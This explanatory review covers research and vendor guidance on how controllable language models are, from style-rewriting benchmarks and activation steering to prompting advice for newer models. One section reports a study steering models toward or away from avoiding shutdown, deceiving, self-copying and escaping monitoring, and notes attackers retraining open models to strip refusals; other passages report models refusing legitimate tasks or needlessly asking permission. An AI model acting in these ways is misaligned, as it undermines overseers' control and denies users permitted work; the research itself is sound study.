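To measure side effects, which a yes-or-no questionnaire can't reveal, Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and film or television synopses. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so that errors could not come from a model acting as judge. In each of 2,048 requests, they named three of the four qualities and specified whether to raise or lower each one, adding "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

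Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased. The best Llama model on this measure, Llama 3.3 70B, still scored 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested and actual changes. A typical rewrite therefore changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one. Larger and newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed the same pattern.

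Overall steering error also changed little with size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.452, while choosing the level of each quality at random would score 0.770. Overall error can stay nearly flat even as calibration improves, because a model that makes bolder edits can get closer on the requested quality while drifting further on the others. Suppose a user asks for a change of 0.4 in one quality. A small model changes that quality by 0.1 in the right direction and shifts another quality by 0.1, while a large model changes each by 0.25. The large model's miscalibration is half the small model's (0.375 against 0.75), but its total error is only slightly lower (0.29 against 0.32).

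Many of the side effects followed a pattern. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. Its error was 0.404 when the user wanted both qualities to rise or fall together, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. Difficult texts are often formal, so a model could make this error by treating the request as evidence of the kind of text the user has in mind. A human editor might do the same, but it counts as a mistake in this test because the user didn't ask for the change in formality.

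### Better prompts, repeated attempts and training

Chang and colleagues then tried to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 model by changing the prompt. A prompt that gave specific advice on how to change each quality, but no warning to leave everything else alone, cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, about the same as the 70B model's score with the standard prompt. No prompt they tried reduced side effects to a low level.

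Repeated sampling worked better. The researchers had the 8B model write several versions of each text and kept the one closest to the target. With four attempts, its median error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Its side effects fell to 0.673, lower than those of any model given one attempt. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did. Vafa and colleagues describe this gap between what a model can produce and what a user can reach with it.

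Steering this way takes many tries, because each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. It also requires picking the best attempt. A program can do this when the target is a word count or a readability score, but someone who wants a letter to sound warmer has to read every version.

The researchers also trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning, using a smaller test of two qualities, reading difficulty and formality. The table shows average scores, which cannot be compared with the medians above.

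| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

One attempt from the model trained on the whole error was closer to the target than the best of 128 attempts before training. Its side effects did not fall, but the earlier score was misleadingly low because the model had copied the source text in 13% of cases, which it stopped doing after training. Training on side effects alone almost removed them, but the model performed much worse on the quality the user wanted to change.

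After training, side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests to move difficulty and formality together, and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 on the harder requests to move them apart. The difference between the two kinds of request shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. This made training appear to separate difficulty from formality, but most of the change came from worse results on the easier requests.

### Asking for a point on a scale

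Words such as "slightly" leave room for interpretation. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models for exact values, such as a story with a formality of 25%. The Apple-led project borrows three ideas from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design systems such as autopilots. A value is reachable if some permitted request produces it from a given starting point. It is controllable if this works from nearly every starting point, which in these tests meant at least 90% of possible conversation openings. A model is well calibrated if it produces the value the user requested.

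Nobody can try every prompt, so the method samples them at random. It divides the scale into N bins and ignores any bin that receives less than a share p of the outputs. To have at most a probability δ of missing a bin that matters, a researcher needs at least N samples and at least this many:

samples = log(δ ÷ N) ÷ log(1 − p)

With ten bins, p at 5% and δ at 5%, the formula gives 104 samples for each opening. A researcher can use it without knowing how the model works, but its guarantee applies only to the kinds of request and opening sampled, so a different style of prompt needs a new test.

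A model can be fully controllable in this sense and still not produce what the user asks for. Two image generators in the study produced every level of colour saturation at some point, but the level they produced was almost unrelated to the one requested.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of size on Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without giving them worked examples. The range of formality that users could obtain kept growing up to 14 billion parameters. Calibration improved most among the smallest models and levelled off between 4 and 8 billion. Even the 14B model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random outputs would miss by 0.33, and the researchers' tolerance was 0.1. The paper describes this comparison as five turns of conversation in one place and a single turn in another, so it's unclear how much feedback the models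 received.

Among the same models, the larger ones were also easier to steer when the target was the length of a string or the average length of the words in a sentence. For string length, the biggest gain came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. For word length, control improved suddenly at 4 billion.

Worked examples could matter more than size. After five examples and five turns of feedback, the 4B Qwen3 model had a median error of 0.09 on formality, well below the 14B model's error without examples. The 4B model usually picked the example closest to the requested formality and changed a word or two. A percentage of formality means little without examples of the scale, so the 14B model's poor calibration may partly reflect an unclear request.

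Feedback alone was less reliable. After each answer, the researchers told the model what formality they had requested, what it had produced and whether the answer was too formal or too informal. The models often overshot the target in their next answers instead of converging on it. The overshoot was more visible in Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B when they had also received examples.

Success on one target did not predict success on another. Gemma 3 4B could reach the full range of formality when given examples and feedback, but the researchers could not reliably get both odd and even numbers from it across the different openings. *Controllable AI* (2026), a later account of the method, names controlling several related qualities at once as the next step, which is the kind of request in which Chang and colleagues found side effects.

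### Steering towards and away from harmful behaviour

The tests so far treat more steering as better, which is harder to defend when the target behaviour is harmful. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios in which a model could avoid shutdown, deceive people, copy itself or escape monitoring. Some theorists expect such behaviour from systems with many different goals, because staying in operation and controlling resources would help achieve most goals.

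Hoscilowicz added a short piece of text to each prompt. One version encouraged this behaviour and the other restrained it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response showed it.

| Qwen3 model | Rate when encouraged | Rate when restrained | Difference | Refusals when restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42 points | 0% |
| 30B base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 35 points | 2.8% |
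| 4B instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 4.2% | 68 points | 5.6% |
| 30B instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% | 79 points | 19.7% |
| 4B reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% | 72 points | 2.8% |
| 30B reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69 points | 21.1% |

A few words moved the 30B instruction-tuned model between 82% and 3%. Further training made much more difference than size, since both base models were harder to steer than the other four models.

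Under the restraining text, the larger instruction-tuned and reasoning models did slightly better than the smaller ones, though the instruction-tuned pair differed by only one scenario. Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting differences of a few points. The larger models also refused to answer far more often, so some of their apparent restraint was a refusal to do the task, which is a side effect if the user had a legitimate request.

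The comparison also exaggerates the difference in size, because Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses fewer parameters per token than the 4B model does. So the results show that a more capable model in this family remained easy to steer, but they provide little evidence about what happens as computation per token grows.

The two additions worked on the same model, so whoever writes the prompt can suppress the harmful behaviour or bring it out about equally easily. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorized steerability, which lets developers and legitimate users get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorized steerability, which lets attackers get behaviour the developer has forbidden. Safety requires high authorized steerability, and security requires low unauthorized steerability. A developer's claim that a new model is easier to control may refer only to authorized steerability.

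The two are hardest to separate when anyone can download a model's parameters. An attacker can then write the whole prompt and retrain the model to remove its refusals. A company that offers a model only through its own service can block some requests and watch for misuse, but attackers can still try to steer the model with their prompts.

### Differences between model families

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, found large differences in how easily models from different developers change position. They gave 11 models descriptions of government actions that restrict a right, such as compulsory national service or surveillance in a shelter after a hurricane. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each written response endorsed the action, from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). Before some of the questions,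 the researchers told the model to act as a staunch defender of individual rights or of government authority.

In English, switching between these two roles changed the average rating by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B's ratings changed the most. Without a role, it endorsed fewer restrictions than almost any other model, but as a defender of government authority it approached the maximum rating of 5. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings changed the least, reaching only 2.4 in the same role.

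Samway and colleagues also compared three or four sizes within each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The effects of the roles looked similar across sizes, and Gemma 3 was highly steerable at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. This suggests steerability varied more between families than between sizes, although Samway and colleagues say their analysis can't rule out an effect of size.

The score is the distance between the results of two opposite prompts, so it doesn't measure whether a model would adopt a moderate position on request. A high score isn't clearly good, either. A novelist who needs a convincing official as a character may want Gemma's flexibility, but a government office that uses a model to review policies may prefer one whose judgement doesn't reverse when somebody changes a sentence in its instructions. Claude was harder to steer in English than in Romanian or Chinese,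 perhaps because its safety training carried over only partly to other languages.

### Changing a model's internal numbers

Activation steering changes a model's internal numbers directly, so it does not depend on how the model interprets an instruction. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on sentences about a concept, such as Paris, and on neutral sentences. The researcher averages the internal numbers at one layer for each group and subtracts the neutral average from the Paris average. The difference is a direction, and adding a multiple of it while the model runs makes the model more likely to mention Paris. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services rarely have.

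These experiments can show whether larger models are harder to steer. They provide only indirect evidence about the claim that larger models infer more from a prompt, because the steering bypasses the prompt.

The two methods also suit different targets. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters, using targets at three levels of detail. For the trait of autonomy, a model had to express autonomy in general, then through self-directed choices, and finally by using the term "self-authored". The score, from 0 to 4, combines how well the response expresses the target, how fluent it is and how well it answers the question. The table shows results for personality traits in Gemma-2 9B.

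| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Direction from a difference of averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Direction learned through training | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Activation steering worked as well as prompting when the target was a general aim, but the simple direction failed completely when the target was a particular term. How well activation steering appears to work therefore depends on how specific a study's targets are. Stronger steering generally brought out the concept more clearly, but too much made the model less fluent and worse at answering the question, so a moderate strength was usually best. Xu and colleagues did not compare model sizes.

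### Activation steering across sizes

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a way to predict which concepts a researcher can steer. The test takes a model's internal numbers at an intermediate layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the last layer's numbers into a choice of token. If this gives the right answer to many questions about a concept, adding a direction at that layer is more likely to steer the concept successfully.

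Across five Pythia models, the number of concepts that passed a threshold on this test rose with model size. The second row of the table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target word, averaged over all 23 concepts.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that the test predicts are steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in probability | 1.1 points | 3.8 points | 2.2 points | 3.0 points | 3.7 points |

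The counts are predictions, and the measured effects of steering support a weaker conclusion. The 410-million-parameter model responded to steering about as strongly as a model with 17 times as many parameters. The test can also be wrong about individual concepts. In Gemma-2 2B, the difference between odd and even numbers easily passed the test's threshold, but steering raised the probability of the target by less than one percentage point.

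The predictions became more accurate in larger models. The correlation between the test score and the measured effect rose from 0.42 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.86 in the largest. Billa also found that steering could work at one layer and fail at another. In Gemma-2 2B, applying a direction for Paris at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris", but applying it at the middle layer, which many researchers choose by default, had no effect.

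This dependence on the method makes it easy to find a false trend with size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With a common procedure, which adds the same multiple of the raw direction at a fixed layer, steering seemed to grow steadily stronger from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one.

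The procedure does not give every model an equal push. If the list of internal numbers has length 10 in one model and 40 in another, adding a direction of length 5 changes the first by 50% and the second by 12.5%. In the Qwen3 models, the raw direction amounted to between 12% and 27% of the existing numbers, with no regular relation to size. Wu and colleagues therefore scaled each push to the model:

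new numbers = old numbers + c × length of the old numbers × direction of length one

With c at 0.1, for example, every model receives a push 10% as large as its existing activations. The researchers used some of the concepts to choose the layer and the value of c for each model, then measured the effect of steering on other concepts. They also checked that the direction for a rival concept had the opposite effect and that random directions did not produce the effect.

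Steering still worked at every size, but the clear upward trend disappeared. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so the true trend could be flat, slightly negative or moderately positive. Fixing the layer and strength by hand could even make larger models look harder to steer. Under one such setting, 88% of concepts passed all the checks in the second-smallest Qwen3 model, but only 25% did in the largest. With settings chosen for each model, these shares were 100% and 75%, and the smallest model's share was 71%.

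The audit also found clear effects in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, so activation steering still works at that scale. The effect was by far the strongest in Gemma-2 27B, and it was nearly equal in Llama 70B and Qwen3 32B. This ranking is weak evidence of how size affects steering, because the models come from different families and the researchers searched fewer settings for them. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which activation steering weakened as models grew. They warn that unscaled pushes can make steering appear to weaken with size as easily as they can make it appear to strengthen.

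An experiment described on LessWrong steered models toward accepting a false answer rather than toward a concept. Larger models became incoherent before they accepted it. This could mean that facts are harder to override in larger models. The concept tests do not measure that, because a story can mention Paris without contradicting anything the model has learned, whereas a false answer has to displace a true one. Incoherent output is also a failure of control, even if it prevents the false answer, because the person steering the model gets neither the intended result nor a usable one.

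## What developers report about prompting their newest models

Users of commercial models steer them mostly with prompts, which can be long. An application usually sends standing instructions, project files and tool descriptions along with the user's request, and its developers have to decide what to keep whenever they switch to a new model. To help them, OpenAI and Anthropic publish guides that show how recent models respond to prompts in real products.

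### More control and more sensitivity

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than the company's earlier models, which gives developers more control over it. It can also be more sensitive to instructions in other files it reads, including AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for coding agents, and skills, which hold guidance for particular kinds of task. OpenAI strongly recommends checking all these files because an unclear or conflicting line in a skill may make Astra pause before finishing the work.

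The larger Qwen3 models in DistractionIF also acted on text inside files, but that text consisted of notes people had written for each other. Skills and AGENTS.md are meant for the model, so a developer would want much of Astra's sensitivity to them.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session or cuts its own work short. This happens most often when the surrounding software shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens, even though the countdown isn't meant as an instruction. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or add a sentence telling the model that it has plenty of room. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all the company's current models, also notes that removing formatting marks from a prompt can reduce the formatting in the answer.

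None of these observations comes with a controlled comparison. OpenAI sells access to Astra and has an interest in presenting it as easy to control. OpenAI called GPT-5 its most steerable model yet in an earlier guide, but reported no measure such as steering error. The warnings are more credible, since a company gains little by publicizing a new model's awkward behavior. But guides focus on what needs changing, so they may say too little about prompts that still work. One exception is Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, which reports that the model performs well on existing Opus 4.7 prompts.

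Like other comparisons of commercial models, the guides can't isolate the effect of size. Comparing models within the GPT-6 family would help, but OpenAI's advice describes behaviour the company observed in Astra, and OpenAI tells developers to test the same prompts on whichever model they choose.

### How an instruction that once worked goes too far

Many of the reported problems arise in the same way. An older model follows an instruction only some of the time, so a developer repeats it or puts it in capitals until the model behaves well enough. A newer model follows the instruction much more consistently, so the emphasis the older model needed is now too strong.

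The developers of Cursor, a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release with a prompt that told the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. Earlier models had needed that encouragement, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5 already gathered information readily. On small tasks, the instruction often made it search repeatedly when it could have relied on what it knew. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search.

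Anthropic similarly advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with plain wording such as "Use this tool when". Developers wrote the emphatic version for models that used tools too rarely, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may respond to it by using tools too often. Opus 5 checks its own work well without a reminder, so an old instruction to verify everything can make it waste time on extra checks.

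A model that follows instructions more closely can seem less capable. Anthropic gives the example of a code reviewer told to report only serious problems. In a hypothetical program with 20 bugs, eight of them serious, an older model finds 12 and reports ten, because it only partly follows the instruction. A newer model finds 16, including all the serious ones, and reports only those eight. The share of bugs reported falls from 50% to 40%, although the newer model found more. Anthropic recommends asking for every bug with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list.

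Anthropic and OpenAI both say their newer models read prompts more literally. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said the model takes instructions literally, whereas earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts of them. As a result, old prompts sometimes produce unexpected results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* says that model reads prompts "in a literal and thorough manner". It advises developers to start again with the smallest prompt that does the job, because instructions written for older models can add noise or make answers mechanical.

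The advice for the latest models is similar. GPT-6.2 Astra already writes concisely, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", but doesn't repeat the warning about skills and project files. That could mean the problem has shrunk, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

A newer model can follow some instructions less closely than its predecessor, however. Claude Fable 5.1 usually complied when prompted to answer directly without deliberating. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports tests in which the same kind of instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking first at medium effort or above. To prevent this, developers now have to lower the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons.

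### Two conflicting rules in a project file

A prompt that several people edit over months can easily end up with contradictory instructions. OpenAI warns that such contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 uses reasoning to try to reconcile the instructions instead of picking one at random. In OpenAI's example, one rule forbids a clinic's booking assistant from scheduling an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, while another tells it to give urgent patients the earliest slot that day without contacting them. OpenAI's correction has the assistant inform the patient first.

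Better instruction following can make such conflicts more disruptive, as in this invented example. One programmer writes "Ask before changing the database code" in a project file. A year later, another adds "Fix failing tests without asking". A user then tells an agent to fix a failing test, and the fault turns out to be in the database code.

Suppose that an older model takes any given rule into account in 60% of runs and a newer one in 95%, and that noticing one rule doesn't affect the chance of noticing the other.

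| Rules the model takes into account | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 90% |
| Only "Ask before changing the database code" | 24% | 5% |
| Only "Fix failing tests without asking" | 24% | 5% |
| Neither | 16% | less than 1% |

The rules conflict only when the model takes both into account, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the older model and 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 for the newer one. The newer model therefore encounters the contradiction about two and a half times as often. It may then reason at length, as GPT-5 does, or pause, as Astra sometimes does, which makes it seem less reliable to the user than the model it replaced.

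The older model's failures are harder to see. In 24% of runs, it considers only the second rule and changes the database code without asking. A pause at least shows the team that something in the file needs attention.

The team could replace both rules with "Fix failing tests without asking, unless the fix changes the database code". If the models follow this rule as often as they noticed the old ones, the newer model will do what the team wants in 95% of runs and the older one in 60%. Noticing rules more often caused the pauses, but it now gives the team more control. For Astra, OpenAI also suggests stating that a user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. That wouldn't help here, because both rules are in the same file and the user mentioned neither.

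OpenAI cautions in its guide to GPT-5.5 that higher reasoning effort can lead to overthinking and worse output when instructions conflict. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5's performance could depend more on the prompt at its minimal reasoning setting than at higher ones.

### Shorter prompts

If a newer model behaves well by default, developers can delete many of the old rules in their prompts. Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gives an example in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for advanced models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

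Contradictions were one reason for the cut. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, they found single requests that both called for documentation as appropriate and prohibited comments. The instructions came from the system prompt, the skills and the user's message. The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning.

The 80% figure overstates how much guidance disappeared, because Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills, which the agent loads when it needs them, and some tool descriptions now load only on request. The evaluations could also miss rare accidents. Anthropic originally wrote strong rules to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and an average score on coding tasks might barely change if these became slightly more common.

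OpenAI reports in its guidance on GPT-5.6 that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66% in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents. Repeating instructions about approval was especially harmful, because a model told again and again to ask first could request permission for safe actions that the user expected it to take. OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions at a time and running the same tests after each cut.

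Neither company reports how its older models perform with the shorter prompts. If the older models would improve just as much, the long prompts were bad for both, and the results would not be evidence of a change in newer models. A fair test needs at least two prompts and two models, with every prompt tried on every model.

### The prompting inversion

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports a small test of three prompts on school mathematics problems, using three OpenAI models. The first prompt contained only the problem, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third also asked for step-by-step work, but told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

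| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Step by step with strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The strict prompt did best on the two earlier models but fell behind the plain step-by-step prompt on GPT-5. Khan calls this reversal the prompting inversion. GPT-5 gave 1,238 correct answers both with the strict prompt and with no instructions, so the strict prompt's rules seem to have cancelled the benefit of asking for step-by-step work. The paper's title overstates the results, since GPT-5 still did best with an instruction to work step by step.

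Khan's examples suggest that GPT-5 took the ban on common sense too literally. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old, and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. The expected reading makes Ben's phone two years old and Brandon's eight. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 read "two times older" as two years older, so it made Ben's phone three years old and Brandon's 12. In another problem, a shirt is discounted by 25% and then by a further 10%. GPT-5 stopped after the first discount because the problem did not give the second one in dollars.

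The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weak. GPT-4o solved four more problems out of 100 with them than with the plain prompt, a difference that could easily be chance, and some of Khan's examples don't show a benefit. In one, the plain prompt also led to the right answer. In another, GPT-4o had to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. With the plain prompt it answered 17, which continues the pattern of adding 1, 2, 3 and 4. Khan counts this as an error because the rule stated in the problem gives 18, but that rule doesn't fit the earlier numbers.

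The loss on GPT-5 is harder to attribute to chance, because GPT-5 got 79 answers wrong on the full set with the strict prompt and 48 with the plain one. However, Khan tested only one kind of task and ran each problem once. The paper's version label for GPT-5 is also dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model, so it's unclear which model produced these results. Even if the inversion is real, the comparison is between successive generations, so GPT-5's training could explain it as well as its size could.

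### Literal obedience or judgement about intent

A developer can train a model to do exactly what an instruction says or to infer what the user wants. In 2025, Anthropic told users of Claude 4 that it had trained the models to follow instructions more precisely, so people who liked the extra work earlier models did unprompted might have to ask for it. Opus 4.8 also tends to interpret instructions literally. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user hasn't made, so a user who wants the same formatting in every section has to say "every section". Anthropic recommends this behaviour for automated systems with carefully tuned prompts, where predictable output matters most.

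Anthropic relied more on the model's judgement with its next generation of models. Claude Code's old system prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Without this rule, older models often wrote incorrect comments, but the rule was wrong for some complicated code and for users with other preferences. The new prompt tells the model to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

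With this change, Anthropic deliberately made the model's output depend on more of the prompt. Under the old rule, a developer could predict the length of a comment without opening the project. Now the same request should produce different comments in projects with different commenting styles, and a badly commented file may lead to more bad comments.

OpenAI has moved its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in a similar direction with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The Spec now follows five values, and faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Under the Spec, an instruction is usually the best evidence of what a person wants, and the model should serve that aim within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed style advice. It argues that more capable models need judgement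 in situations that no instruction covers.

This resembles the view that a prompt is evidence and an explicit instruction is a very strong cue. A model that treats instructions this way can recover from bad wording, but it can also depart from a clear instruction if it infers the person's aim incorrectly.

Even a short request can be ambiguous. Anthropic notes that if a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, although the user may have wanted it to make them. OpenAI gives developers a sample instruction for GPT-6 to treat phrases such as "can you" as requests to do the work. Anthropic supplies one sample prompt that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it wait for a clear instruction. Developers can therefore choose either reading, but a user who doesn't know the developer's choice can't be sure whether the model will suggest changes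 or make them.

The more a model does on its own, the more choices it has to make that the prompt left open. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* says that the model makes its best guess in these cases, and that longer work leaves more open. Fable was the first model for which the guide's author found that the quality of the work depended mainly on being able to clear up those gaps. Fable 5 also occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

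Giving the reason for an instruction can make its intent clearer. In Anthropic's example, a developer who doesn't want ellipses in an answer explains that a speech program will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can generalize from that explanation, perhaps by avoiding other symbols that are hard to read aloud, which a rule against ellipses alone wouldn't cover.

When a model still does something unexpected, the developer needs to find which part of the prompt caused it. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6 to name the skill file that made it pause, quote the relevant line, and separate what the line requires from how it interpreted the line. The model's explanation could be wrong, so a developer should also check it by removing the line and rerunning the task several times.
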